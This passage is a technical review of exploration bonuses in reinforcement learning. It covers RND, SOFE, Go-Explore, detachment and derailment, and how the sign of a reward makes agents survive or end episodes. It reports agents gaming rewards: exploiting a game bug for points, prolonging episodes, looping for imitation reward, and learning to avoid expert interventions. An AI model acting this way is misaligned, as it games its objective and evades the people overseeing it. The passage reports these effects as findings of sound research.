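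But training doesn't always find a way to lower the penalty. In one test, *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) removed the task reward, so the policy had little to do except reduce an RND penalty. With all but one design of the fixed network, the penalty stayed much higher for the policy's actions than for the recorded actions, so the policy had failed to find even the low-penalty actions known to exist. With the remaining design, the policy lowered the penalty and learned to imitate the recorded behaviour.

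DRND also worked better than RND as a penalty. Yang and colleagues report average scores of 86.0 with DRND and 82.6 with RND on 18 datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, and 76.0 with DRND and 60.9 with RND on six maze tasks. The RND policies may have scored lower because they exploited false familiarity, or because they could not reduce the penalty even where they should have, but the scores do not distinguish between the two.

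## Bonuses that fade: outdated values, detachment and derailment

Even an exact measure of novelty can mislead an agent, because the bonus keeps falling while the agent acts on what it has learned about it so far. The agent can keep returning to a place where the bonus is gone, or fail to reach one where plenty remains.

### Values that describe a bonus that is gone

Most learning algorithms correct their estimates gradually. In the simplest case, the agent keeps an estimate Q of what an action earns. After each try, it moves Q a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the reward it has just received:

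new Q = Q + α(reward − Q)

Suppose an action has earned a bonus of 1 for so long that Q is also 1, and the bonus then drops to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining gap between Q and the new bonus, so the gap after n updates is 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ. Q therefore takes 21 updates to come within 0.1 of the new bonus. If another action offers a steady 0.3, the agent will keep choosing the old one for 15 more tries.

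The delay is longer for the states that lead to the bonus. Suppose the agent reaches the place through a doorway that gives no reward, and values the doorway by its current estimate for the place beyond. If both estimates start at 1 and the agent updates each once per trip, the doorway's estimate needs 37 updates to come within 0.1 of the correct value, because each update moves it towards an estimate that is also out of date.

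An agent that keeps going back for this reason wastes experience, but it isn't exploiting its bonus, since it collects only 0.1 each time and a better learner would leave sooner. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes that learning a moving target takes more data, especially when the task reward never changes.

Replay can make the problem worse. Many agents store their experience in a buffer and train on random samples from it. If the buffer stores each bonus as the agent received it, the agent keeps training on outdated bonuses. Suppose half the samples of an action carry the old bonus of 1 and half carry the current 0.1. The estimate will hover around 0.55 until the old samples leave the buffer, no matter how many updates the agent makes.

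### Keeping the estimates up to date

A common remedy is to divide the bonus by its typical recent size, as VIME does. This normalisation keeps the overall scale steady but doesn't update the estimate for any particular place. It can even change a place's bonus when the raw bonus there hasn't changed, since the normalised bonus rises if all the others fall tenfold.

A designer can keep replayed bonuses current by storing transitions without them and computing each bonus when the agent trains on the transition. Every sample in the example would then have a bonus of 0.1. This requires an extra pass through the novelty network for each sample, and the estimate still takes 21 updates to catch up.

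Another approach, DeRL, trains one policy to explore and a separate one to do the task, so the fading bonus doesn't disturb the task policy. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, object that the exploring policy still has to learn from a changing reward. They attribute the difficulty to missing information. For example, a reward that follows one rule on odd steps and another on even steps seems to change unpredictably if the agent can't tell odd steps from even ones. If it can, the reward follows a fixed, or stationary, rule.

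Their method, SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration), therefore adds the numbers that determine the bonus to the agent's observation. For a count-based bonus, these are the visit counts of all states. In the example, taking the action when its count is 1 and taking it when its count is 100 become different situations with separate values. The old estimate of 1 remains correct for the first, so the agent doesn't have to unlearn it. The agent can also take into account that its visits will use up the bonus, because each visit changes the counts predictably.

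The drawback is a much larger set of situations. Ten rooms with counts from 0 to 9 give 10 billion combinations, so a network has to generalise from the few it is trained on. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect networks to be better at this than at following a changing reward. They also apply SOFE to two other bonuses. For E3B, they add the matrix C, which determines the bonus, to the observation. For a bonus that rewards states with low probability under a simple model of past visits, it is enough to add the model's mean and variance. In RND, the predictor's weights change, and there are far too many of them to add to an observation directly.

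In mazes without a goal, SOFE generally increased the share of the map that agents covered, and it did the same in a large 3D world with lava, water and jump pads. The researchers then gave one maze a goal that agents could reach only through a sequence of 75 coordinated actions. Without a bonus, agents never reached it. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score, but only with SOFE, even though one of them had a memory and could in principle have learned to keep count by itself. With E3B, agents consistently reached the goal in a set of ever-changing mazes only when they could also see the matrix.

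Visit counts also record where the agent has been, so some of the gain may come from better memory rather than a steadier objective. The comparison with DeRL is also less clear than the claim that SOFE does better on the harder versions of DeepSea suggests. DeepSea resembles the grid with a treasure chest that Osband and colleagues used, and it gets harder as the grid grows. The results table shows average scores for three standard learning algorithms.

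| Grid size | DQN, DeRL | DQN, SOFE | A2C, DeRL | A2C, SOFE | PPO, DeRL | PPO, SOFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

SOFE leads consistently on the three largest grids only with DQN, and the standard deviations there are around 0.3. DQN is the only one of the three algorithms that normally learns from replayed experience. With SOFE, each old bonus in the replay buffer comes with the counts that produced it, which may be why DQN gained the most, though the experiment didn't test this.

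### Detachment

Ecoffet and colleagues define detachment as losing track of interesting areas to explore from. An area is interesting if evidence, such as a low visit count, suggests that it could lead somewhere new. The algorithm loses track of an area if it stops trying to go there before exploring it thoroughly.

Suppose each of the two mazes in their example is a single route of 20 positions, and the bonus for a position is 1/√N.

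1. The agent starts between the mazes and happens to go west. Every new position pays 1, so the bonus teaches it the route one step at a time.
2. By the time it has mastered the first ten positions, it has visited each of them 100 times, and they pay only 0.1. The ten positions beyond them would still pay 1.
3. A few random actions take the agent into the east maze, where every position pays 1. It learns this route to the end, until all 20 positions pay 0.1.
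4. Training on the east maze changes the weights that produced the western route, and the agent forgets the way. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.
5. The agent is between the mazes again. A full walk west would earn 10 × 0.1 + 10 × 1 = 11, and a full walk east only 2. But the first ten steps pay the same in both directions, so nothing near the start favours the west.

If the western route has ten forks with two branches each, an agent that chooses at random will reach the unexplored half about once in 1,024 tries. When the agent first took this route, a large bonus after each fork signaled progress. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that an agent that needed the bonus to reach such a place will probably not get back there once the bonus is gone.

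Letting the bonus grow back over time would reward the route again, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the agent could then repeat the whole cycle indefinitely. A replay buffer could keep the western route in the training data, but it would have to be very large, and a buffer that large makes training less stable. An episodic bonus like the one in Never Give Up rewards the route again in every episode.

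This example depends on the agent forgetting. An agent that stores its values in a table changes only the entries for states it visits, so its estimates for the west would stay as they were when it left. Those outdated estimates would help by leading the agent back west once it had collected the bonuses in the east.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *BeBold* that even a table of visit counts doesn't guarantee balanced exploration. They consider several corridors that lead away from a starting point, with a bonus of 1/N for a state visited N times. The agent strongly prefers the longest corridor, which offers the largest total bonus. If two corridors are long, the agent may alternate between them, because the counts in one become comparatively low while it is in the other. A third corridor can remain unexplored for a very long time.

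BeBold instead pays for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar territory:

bonus = max(1/N(sₜ₊₁) − 1/N(sₜ), 0)

The agent receives this bonus only on its first visit to the new state in an episode. In a corridor whose first ten positions have counts of 100 and whose eleventh has a count of 1, the agent earns nothing for moving between the first ten, 0.99 for stepping to the eleventh, and nothing for moving to another position with a count of 1. The total hardly depends on the corridor's length, so the agent has no reason to favour long corridors. In practice, BeBold uses RND's error in place of 1/N, much as NovelD does.

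With this bonus, agents solved the 12 hardest MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps, while agents using the other methods got no reward on half of them. Zhang and colleagues also report measuring much less detachment in MiniGrid. But BeBold doesn't help an agent that has forgotten the way to the edge of the explored area, because the agent gets no bonus on the familiar part of the route. The method probably reduces detachment by keeping several routes in use, so the network has less time to forget any of them.

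### Derailment

Derailment occurs when an agent's exploratory actions prevent it from returning to a state it has visited before. Suppose a promising room lies at the end of a route of 100 exact moves, and the agent knows the route perfectly but replaces 5% of its moves with random ones. If any wrong move ruins the attempt, the agent's chance of arriving is at least 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and not much higher if few random moves are right. Reducing random moves to 1% raises this minimum to about 37%, but the agent then makes only about one random move in a hundred after it arrives, when it should be exploring.

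Gradually reducing the randomness during training doesn't resolve this conflict, because the agent reliably reaches the distant room only once it has almost stopped exploring. Ideally, a policy would be confident in familiar states and try many different actions elsewhere, but neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike any in their training data. Designers can add a reward for varied actions, but it usually applies equally along the whole route.

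Detachment and derailment can look the same, since in both cases the agent stops reaching a place that still offers a large bonus. Switching off the random actions would tell them apart. A derailed agent would then go straight to that place, while a detached agent would still stay away because it has forgotten the route and the bonus along it has faded.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both problems. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached, and it returns to one of them without exploring before it starts to explore from there. The 2019 version shrinks each frame to 11 by 8 grey pixels with a few levels of brightness, and treats all frames that then look the same as one cell. It repeats the following steps:

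1. The algorithm picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising cells, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. It restores the game to the state saved with that cell.
3. It takes random actions for up to 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, each with the saved game, the score and the sequence of actions that led there. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old record.

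In the two-maze example, the halfway point of the west maze stays in the archive while the algorithm explores the east maze. The algorithm can return to that point at any time, without random actions throwing it off course. Go-Explore still favours novelty, but it uses visit counts to choose a starting point rather than as a reward, so no learned value can become outdated. This phase doesn't use a neural network.

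The result is a list of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly the same way every time. In a second phase, a network learns to play under random disturbances. It starts near the end of a recorded run and practises until it scores at least as well as the recording. It then starts a little earlier and repeats the process until it can play from the beginning.

In 2019, networks trained with Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge without any game-specific knowledge, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods with bonuses. When the researchers defined the cells by the character's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to 666,474. In Pitfall!, where no earlier method had scored above zero under comparable conditions, Go-Explore averaged 59,494 with game-specific knowledge but found no reward without it.

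Although the search used no exploration bonus, it also found a way to exploit the game's own score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a certain sequence of actions triggers a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room indefinitely and collect gems worth 1,000 points each. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the best-scoring recording used this bug. The researchers removed such recordings before training the networks.

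### The dispute over resetting the game

The first announcement of Go-Explore started a debate about whether researchers should let an algorithm restore saved games. The comparison with 11,500 points is uneven because Go-Explore explored a version of the game with no randomness, while most of the earlier agents had to cope with randomness throughout training. All the agents faced some randomness in testing. Restoring saved games instead of replaying the actions also cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.

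Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, and that a designer who needs a reliable robot need not care whether its early training involved randomness. They propose separate benchmarks for problems where randomness matters only in the final test and problems where it matters throughout. A robot that learns in the real world belongs to the second group, because its surroundings can't be restored to a saved state.

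They also describe how restoring saved states can mislead the search. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy highway, and there is a bridge some distance away. If the algorithm saves its progress after every lucky dodge, it will eventually get the robot across the road itself. This route is shorter, so it replaces the one over the bridge, although no policy could follow it safely in real traffic.

The later version of Go-Explore in *First return, then explore* doesn't need to restore saved game states. A policy learns to travel to any cell in the archive by following the cells on the best known route, and it earns a reward for each cell it reaches. If it gets stuck, the algorithm makes its actions more random until it moves on. After it arrives, the algorithm explores either with random actions or by giving the policy new goals. The policy trains with sticky actions throughout. With cells based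 on knowledge of each game, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!.

Go-Explore doesn't depend on resets for its high scores, but they help a great deal. With similar knowledge of the game, the version in the same paper that restores saved states averaged 1,731,645 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Another group independently developed DTSIL, which also keeps an archive and trains a policy to return to the archived states. After 3.2 billion frames, DTSIL scored about 18,000 points less than the policy-based Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge, even though it had trained and played without sticky actions.

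### Is the diagnosis right?

Ecoffet and colleagues hypothesize that bonuses fail because of detachment and derailment, and later work often takes this for granted. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), for example, cites detachment as a reason why methods that reward novelty are brittle. According to Aubret and colleagues, detachment prompted research on methods that plan at several levels, and derailment prompted research on methods that go straight to the edge of the known area.

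Go-Explore's scores don't measure detachment or derailment. Its archive, resets, simplified images, long runs of repeated actions and separate training phase all distinguish it from an agent with a bonus, and any of these could have raised the score. Agents with bonuses can also get past such problems. At about the same time, Agent57, which builds on Never Give Up and still uses bonuses, outscored humans on every game in the standard Atari set. It needed 100 billion frames and played without sticky actions. Go-Explore used 30 to 40 billion frames and did better than Agent57 on seven of the 11 games that Ecoffet and colleagues compared.

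Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022), in *First Go, then Post-Explore*, isolated one part of the method. Their agent picks a state it has rarely visited and travels there with a learned policy. In one version, the episode then ends. In the other, the agent then takes a fixed number of random actions, called post-exploration. They compared the two versions in three MiniGrid tasks and two simulated control tasks, testing how well each agent could reach any given state with its random actions switched off. They counted the extra steps as part of the training, so the agent that used post-exploration did not get more experience than the other.

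Post-exploration helped in all five tasks. In a maze of four rooms, the agent without it had barely entered the last room after 200,000 steps and had spent most of its time near the start. The agent with post-exploration had thoroughly explored three rooms and begun on the fourth. In the control tasks, the two agents did about equally well at the beginning, when neither could reach its goals, and at the end, when both had explored everything.

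This is good evidence for exploring after arrival, but it says little about derailment or detachment. Both versions could take exploratory actions on the way to the goal, so the experiment didn't test whether such actions keep an agent from arriving. Both remembered the states they had visited, so neither could lose track of them as an agent with only a bonus might. In the four rooms, Yang and colleagues used three rates of random action (0%, 10% and 30%) but averaged the results across them. Separate results for each rate would have come closer to a test of derailment.

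The most direct measurement comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a standard learning algorithm a count-based bonus and the same cells that Go-Explore used. The algorithm earned no task reward in 2 billion frames, whereas Go-Explore found ways of doing the task within 20 million. The researchers examined the visit counts in 20 of the runs with the bonus. In every run, the arm had touched and grasped the object at least once. In 18 of them, the count for grasping was at most a tenth of the count for touching.

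The cells for grasping were often among those with the lowest counts, so they gave some of the highest bonuses. The arm had therefore found a rewarding state but failed to return to it reliably, which rules out the explanation that it never discovered how to grasp. Ecoffet and colleagues take this as evidence of derailment, but the counts don't show that random actions were the cause. Grasping is hard to learn even without random actions, and the algorithm may never have learned the movement well enough to repeat it. Running the trained policies without random actions would have distinguished between the two explanations.

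The evidence for detachment is thinner. The two mazes are a hypothetical example, and the robot arm's failure wasn't detachment, because the bonus for grasping was still there. A proper test would record which promising places an agent has reached, whether it stops visiting them, and whether it can still find its way back when the designer restores the bonus along the route.

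## Death, episode endings and the incentive to survive

A bonus can also change how long an agent's episodes last. The agent collects no reward after an episode ends, so the learning algorithm assigns a value of zero to everything after that point. Ending the episode is therefore worse than continuing if the remaining steps would have brought positive total reward, and better if the total would have been negative.

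### How the sign of the bonus matters

Suppose every step pays a bonus of 0.01, the discount factor is 0.99, and reaching a goal pays 1 and ends the episode. An agent that never finishes collects

0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99² + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1

which is as much as the goal pays. Waiting one step before finishing reduces the goal's value from 1 to 0.99 and earns 0.01, so the agent breaks even. With a bonus of 0.02, every step of delay earns more than it costs, and the best policy is never to finish. The distance to the goal makes no difference, because the agent collects the bonus on the way there in any case. With a discount factor of 0.999, any bonus above 0.001 is enough.

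Now suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and the goal is 100 steps away. After discounting, the penalties total 0.63 and the goal reward is worth 0.37, so the trip has a value of −0.27. If the agent can instead end the episode by stepping into a pit beside it, it loses only 0.01.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards are never negative and the agent has something to gain by living, it avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death. Adding the same amount to every reward normally leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but here it can switch the agent between avoiding and seeking death, because the value of death stays at zero.

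Most novelty bonuses are never negative, so they give the agent an incentive to survive. This incentive should weaken as the bonus fades, although dividing the bonus by its typical recent size can sustain it. Episodic Curiosity is an exception. Its bonus is α(β − C), where C is higher in more familiar places, so with β at 0.5 the bonus turns negative in familiar places. Savinov and colleagues note that the choice of β could make episodes shorter or longer. They found that 0.5 works well when episodes have a fixed length, and they prefer 1 when the length can vary. With β at 1, the bonus is never negative because C never exceeds 1, so it gives the agent no reason to end an episode early, but it may give the agent a reason to prolong one.

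Designers sometimes want agents to have an incentive to survive. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots to walk, gives a constant reward at every step to discourage early endings. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that a miscalculated exploration bonus can lead language models into prolonged, inefficient exploration of long lines of reasoning.

A reward can harm learning even when it is too small to change the best policy. In one experiment in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, agents had to find an invisible path across a grid, and any step off the path sent them back. Adding a tiny reward for re-entering known tiles lowered the success rates of five kinds of network with memory from 14–20% to 2–7%, averaged over ten runs each. Collected forever, this reward would have been worth about 0.16, compared with 1 for success. But that comparison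 assumes the agent can reach the goal. Early in training it rarely does, so a small certain reward is probably worth more than an unlikely success. Adding an E3B or NovelD bonus eliminated the drop in success rates.

### Death as "just another transition"

Burda and colleagues' large-scale study tested what agents learn from curiosity alone. Atari games usually end when the player fails, so an agent that receives a signal when the episode ends can learn something about the task from it. According to the study, a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 for dying is enough for a high score in Breakout, where staying alive means hitting the ball. An agent could therefore learn to survive from any positive bonus, even one that had nothing to do with novelty. With negative rewards, the agent would try to end the game as quickly as possible.

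Burda and colleagues therefore removed the end-of-episode signal. A learning algorithm usually estimates the value of a step as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but leaves out the second part when an episode ends. They kept it and treated the opening of the next game as the state that follows death, so that death became, in their words, "just another transition" for the agent.

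Suppose an agent has reached an unexplored area where it can expect 5 in discounted bonus, and the walk there from the start takes 50 steps and yields no bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's expected return at the start is 5 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 3. If it dies and restarts, it therefore loses about 2, compared with 5 if the return ended at death. If the walk takes 200 steps, the expected return at the start is only about 0.7, and the agent loses about 4.3 by dying.

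This fits Burda and colleagues' finding that their agents still avoided dying without the end-of-episode signal. The researchers attribute this to the start of the game being familiar and predictable. Removing the signal doesn't remove all information about the task, because the game still sends players back when they fail. In a maze that returns the agent to the start when it reaches the goal, the incentive to avoid familiar places could keep it away from the goal. An agent in a fully explored dead end might gain by dying if the nearest unexplored corridor begins near the start.

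Work outside curiosity research shows that an agent can learn a lot from episode endings alone. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop the agent when it went wrong. When the researchers treated each stop as the end of the episode, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, even without a penalty for them, and its success rate collapsed. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) deliberately uses episode endings as its only information about failure, and improves both survival and goal-reaching. Whether to hide endings from the agent depends on whether the designer wants to study exploration by itself or get a task done.

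### A bonus return that continues after game over

The paper that introduced RND also lets the bonus return continue across episodes, but for a different reason. Burda and colleagues describe a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If she fails, the game ends and she has to replay the dull early part. An agent whose bonus return stopped at game over would treat failure as losing all future bonuses, which could make it too cautious.

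For example, suppose the manoeuvre succeeds 20% of the time, the secret room is worth 10 in future bonus, and playing safe is worth 3. If failure is worth nothing, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent plays safe. If failure leads to a new game worth 2, the attempt is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so the agent tries it.

If the task reward were treated in the same way, an agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately lose the game and repeat this forever. Suppose each round takes 60 steps and gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that has just collected the reward can expect a discounted return of about 1.2 from further rounds. A reward of 10 that lies 500 steps ahead has a discounted value of only 0.07. If the task return stops at game over, losing on purpose brings no further reward, so the agent has a reason to keep playing.

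A lifetime bonus such as RND largely avoids this loophole, since the opening of the game soon stops being novel. An agent could still gain from restarting if its bonus is episodic and its return runs across episodes, because the opening counts as new in every game.

To combine the two returns, Burda and colleagues gave the value network two outputs, or heads. One estimates the future task reward up to game over, and the other estimates the future bonus across games. The agent acts on their sum:

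V = V(task) + V(bonus)

The heads can also use different discount factors. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the task reward's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but then raising the bonus's factor too made it worse.

Burda and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on the same game between a bonus return that continued across episodes and one that stopped at game over. Without task reward, agents found more rooms with the continuing return, and one run found 21. With task reward, the continuing return still led to more rooms, but the gap was smaller and average scores were similar. They think the task reward helped preserve useful behaviour in both groups.

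They had also expected two heads to help when both returns stopped at game over, but a single head did slightly better. The extra rooms therefore seem to come from the continuing return rather than the separate estimate. A second head can still affect learning. *When should agents explore?* (2021), which also used one for an RND bonus, cautions against directly comparing agents with and without the extra head, because it gives the network something more to learn from.

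### Playing with danger

RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge kept playing with skulls and other dangers once they had collected the task reward within their reach, and Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. The continuing return may help to explain this. An agent at that stage expects little further task reward, so it would lose little of that reward by dying. Its pursuit of novelty bonuses would be delayed only by the time it takes to get back to something interesting.

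Dangerous moments can also produce a large bonus. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND bonus over one episode and labelled the events at its peaks, which included eight narrow escapes from enemies and four lost lives. This fits their tentative suggestion that dangerous moments attract the agents because they are rare.

This account is based on watching trained agents. The comparison of the two kinds of return measured rooms and scores, but not how often the agents sought out danger. If the continuing return encourages agents to seek danger, those whose bonus return stops at game over should do so less often.

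### Survival bias in imitation learning

The clearest experiments on the sign of a reward come from imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one common method, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. That reward can be defined as −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or as log D, which is always negative.

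*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how the positive version can go wrong. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another policy returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A discriminator trained to tell the two apart outputs a D of 0.5 for the first move and 2/3 for the last, which gives rewards of 0.69 and 1.10. The move back gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a total reward of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44, because the detour collects the first reward twice.

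They also replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, which gives the agent a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it does. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. In two tasks that a robot arm had to finish quickly, the positive reward failed completely despite 600 demonstrations.

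Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by learning a reward for the state after the ending, instead of fixing it at zero. In the example at the start of this section, if the bonus of 0.01 per step continued after the goal, finishing would be worth 2 and staying 1. The robot arm learned quickly with this correction. The evidence for the effect is strong because they compared agents with and without the correction.

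In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested the method in grid worlds, some of which could also end in failure. They trained three agents per setting and recorded 20 attempts by each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Choose the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
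|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward after the ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with the positive reward always ran into the time limit, which confirms that they were prolonging their episodes. In the empty room, agents could learn the task from a constant negative reward alone, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. Where several doors ended the episode, agents with that negative reward tended to open the nearest one. Jena and colleagues argue that the learned reward does badly there because it doesn't distinguish success from other endings, although they tested their own adaptation of the method.

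None of these agents had a novelty bonus, and a bonus that fades would have a weaker effect. But their results show that the sign of a constant reward alone can determine whether an agent finishes.

### When the clock ends the episode

Training often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps to give the agent a fresh start. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that if the task has no deadline, algorithms should not treat such a stop as a real ending, the way they treat a fall or a crash. Their correction adds the estimated value of the last state, as if the episode had continued.

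The experiments compared agents with and without the correction, using the same ten random seeds for both. The corrected agents did significantly better in Hopper and in a two-legged walking task. Although they trained on episodes of only 200 steps, they learned to hop for at least a million steps.

If the deadline is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains. In Hopper, agents with this information learned to leap forward just before time ran out. Agents trained without it, and with no discounting, learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying alive.

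This correction differs from how Burda and colleagues treat death. Suppose the episode stops while the agent is in the unexplored area worth 5, and the start is worth 3. A standard algorithm values the agent's future at 0, Burda and colleagues' method at 3, and Pardo and colleagues' at 5. The value of 3 suits a death that the agent could have avoided, because death sends it back to the start. A time limit would have stopped the agent wherever it was, so it shouldn't lower the area's value below 5.

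## When the bonus outweighs the task

An agent trained on a task reward plus a bonus learns to maximise their sum. If the bonus is large enough, the policy with the highest sum may neglect the task altogether.

### The weight at which noise wins

Suppose an agent can either repeat a loop of actions that earns a task reward of 0.1 per step or watch the coin-flip pixel, which earns no task reward but an average bonus of 0.25 per step. As before, β is the weight on the bonus.

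With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and watching the pixel is worth 25β. The two are equal at β = 0.4, so the best policy switches from always doing the task at β = 0.39 to never doing it at β = 0.41.

Above the threshold, more training doesn't help, because the bonus from random noise never fades and so changes which policy is best. A strange object with a count-based bonus of 1/√N would only delay the agent. With β at 1, the agent would visit it about 100 times, until the bonus had fallen to 0.1, and then go back to the loop.

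A bonus can also keep an agent from finding the task reward. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small map where the agent earns 1 for every step it stays at a spot at the top. The agent sees only the 5-by-5-pixel square around it. Red dots appear in new random places along a corridor at the bottom in every episode, so RND kept giving a bonus there throughout training. Agents with this bonus earned less task reward than agents trained on the task reward alone.

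### Why one weight doesn't suit every task

If the loop earned 10 points per step instead of 0.1, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 40, even though the task would be the same. Scores differ at least this much between Atari games. The agents in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) score about 100 in Boxing and over 1.5 million in Atlantis. The balance also shifts during a single training run, because the bonus shrinks as places become familiar and the task reward grows as the agent improves.

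Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, measured how much the bonus's weight matters. They tried nine values from 0.01 to 100 in two small environments, DeepSea and Hallway, which they designed themselves. In Hallway, the agent starts at the left end of a corridor. It earns 1 when it first reaches a goal further along, plus 1 for every ten steps it stays there. Moving right or staying put costs 0.01 per step. In some versions, the corridor continues past the goal, so an agent that keeps exploring leaves the reward behind.

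Agents in Hallway learned nothing significant when the bonus weight was very large or very small, and even a modest change in the weight could determine whether they learned at all. The bonus disrupted training if it faded slowly and hardly affected exploration if it faded quickly. Schäfer and colleagues add that searching for the best weight is itself a kind of exploration. Researchers who report only the best setting leave out how much searching it took to find it, and that search may have helped find the solution.

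Chen and colleagues searched for the best bonus weight separately in several Atari games, and no weight consistently improved RND's scores. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward helped a great deal in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. The difficulty of exploring a game doesn't reliably predict the best weight either. James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet agents did better there with a large bonus than with a small one.

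### Do gains in Montezuma's Revenge carry over?

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) extended their earlier comparison to 60 Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy exploration. Across the other games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. The gains weren't concentrated in games that are hard to explore, so the agents weren't simply giving up points in easy games to do better in hard ones.

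A possible explanation is that the researchers had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, where task reward is so rare that an agent loses little of it by pursuing a large bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues checked this by retuning pseudo-counts and RND on five other games. Scores rose in those games. In Seaquest, for example, the pseudo-count agents' lead over ε-greedy grew from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus did better in easy games outside the five. Training on a billion frames instead of 200 million didn't help in the hard games either.

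The most consistent method was NoisyNets, which uses no bonus and instead adds random noise to the weights of the agent's network. It did worse than most of the bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, however. In their 2019 paper, Ali Taïga and colleagues attribute its consistency to optimising the true reward instead of a proxy. This fits the idea that bonuses distract agents from the task, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

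A smaller test in the large-scale study looks more favourable to bonuses, but its result is compatible with the larger comparison and adds little to the case for them. Burda and colleagues gave the task reward a weight of 1.0 and a prediction-error bonus a weight of 0.01, without tuning either. The bonus raised the average score in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards, but each setting had only three runs. In Venture, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, so only one of the three runs scored any points. In Private Eye, the average fell from 5,020 to 3,037. Burda and colleagues saw no large difference overall and thought the weights probably needed tuning.

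### Lowering the weight on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to reduce β during training. If β falls linearly from 1 to 0, the pixel stops being the better choice when β drops below 0.4, 60% of the way through the schedule. By the end, the agent trains on the task reward alone.

Forbes and colleagues discuss a method of this kind called PIES, which reduces the bonus's weight until it reaches zero. They point out that PIES preserves the best policy by removing the bonus for part of training, so a designer has to balance the bonus's benefits against its drawbacks. An agent that hasn't found the task reward before the bonus runs out gets no further help from it.

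In Atari tests by Chen and colleagues, steadily lowering the bonus's weight worked better than keeping it fixed, but the right time to stop exploring varied by game. The researchers' own method adjusts the weight automatically. In Carnival, agents trained with this method improved suddenly near the end of training, as it was giving the bonus more weight again, whereas a falling schedule would have given it less.

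### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

In DeRL, the method of Schäfer and colleagues, only the exploring policy acts in the environment and trains with the bonus. The task policy learns from the recorded experience, using the task reward alone. In the example with β at 1, the exploring policy would settle in front of the pixel. The task policy would still learn to choose the loop, but only if the exploring policy had tried it often enough.

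Learning from another policy's experience brings its own difficulties. A common correction multiplies the effect of each recorded action by

probability under the task policy / probability under the exploring policy

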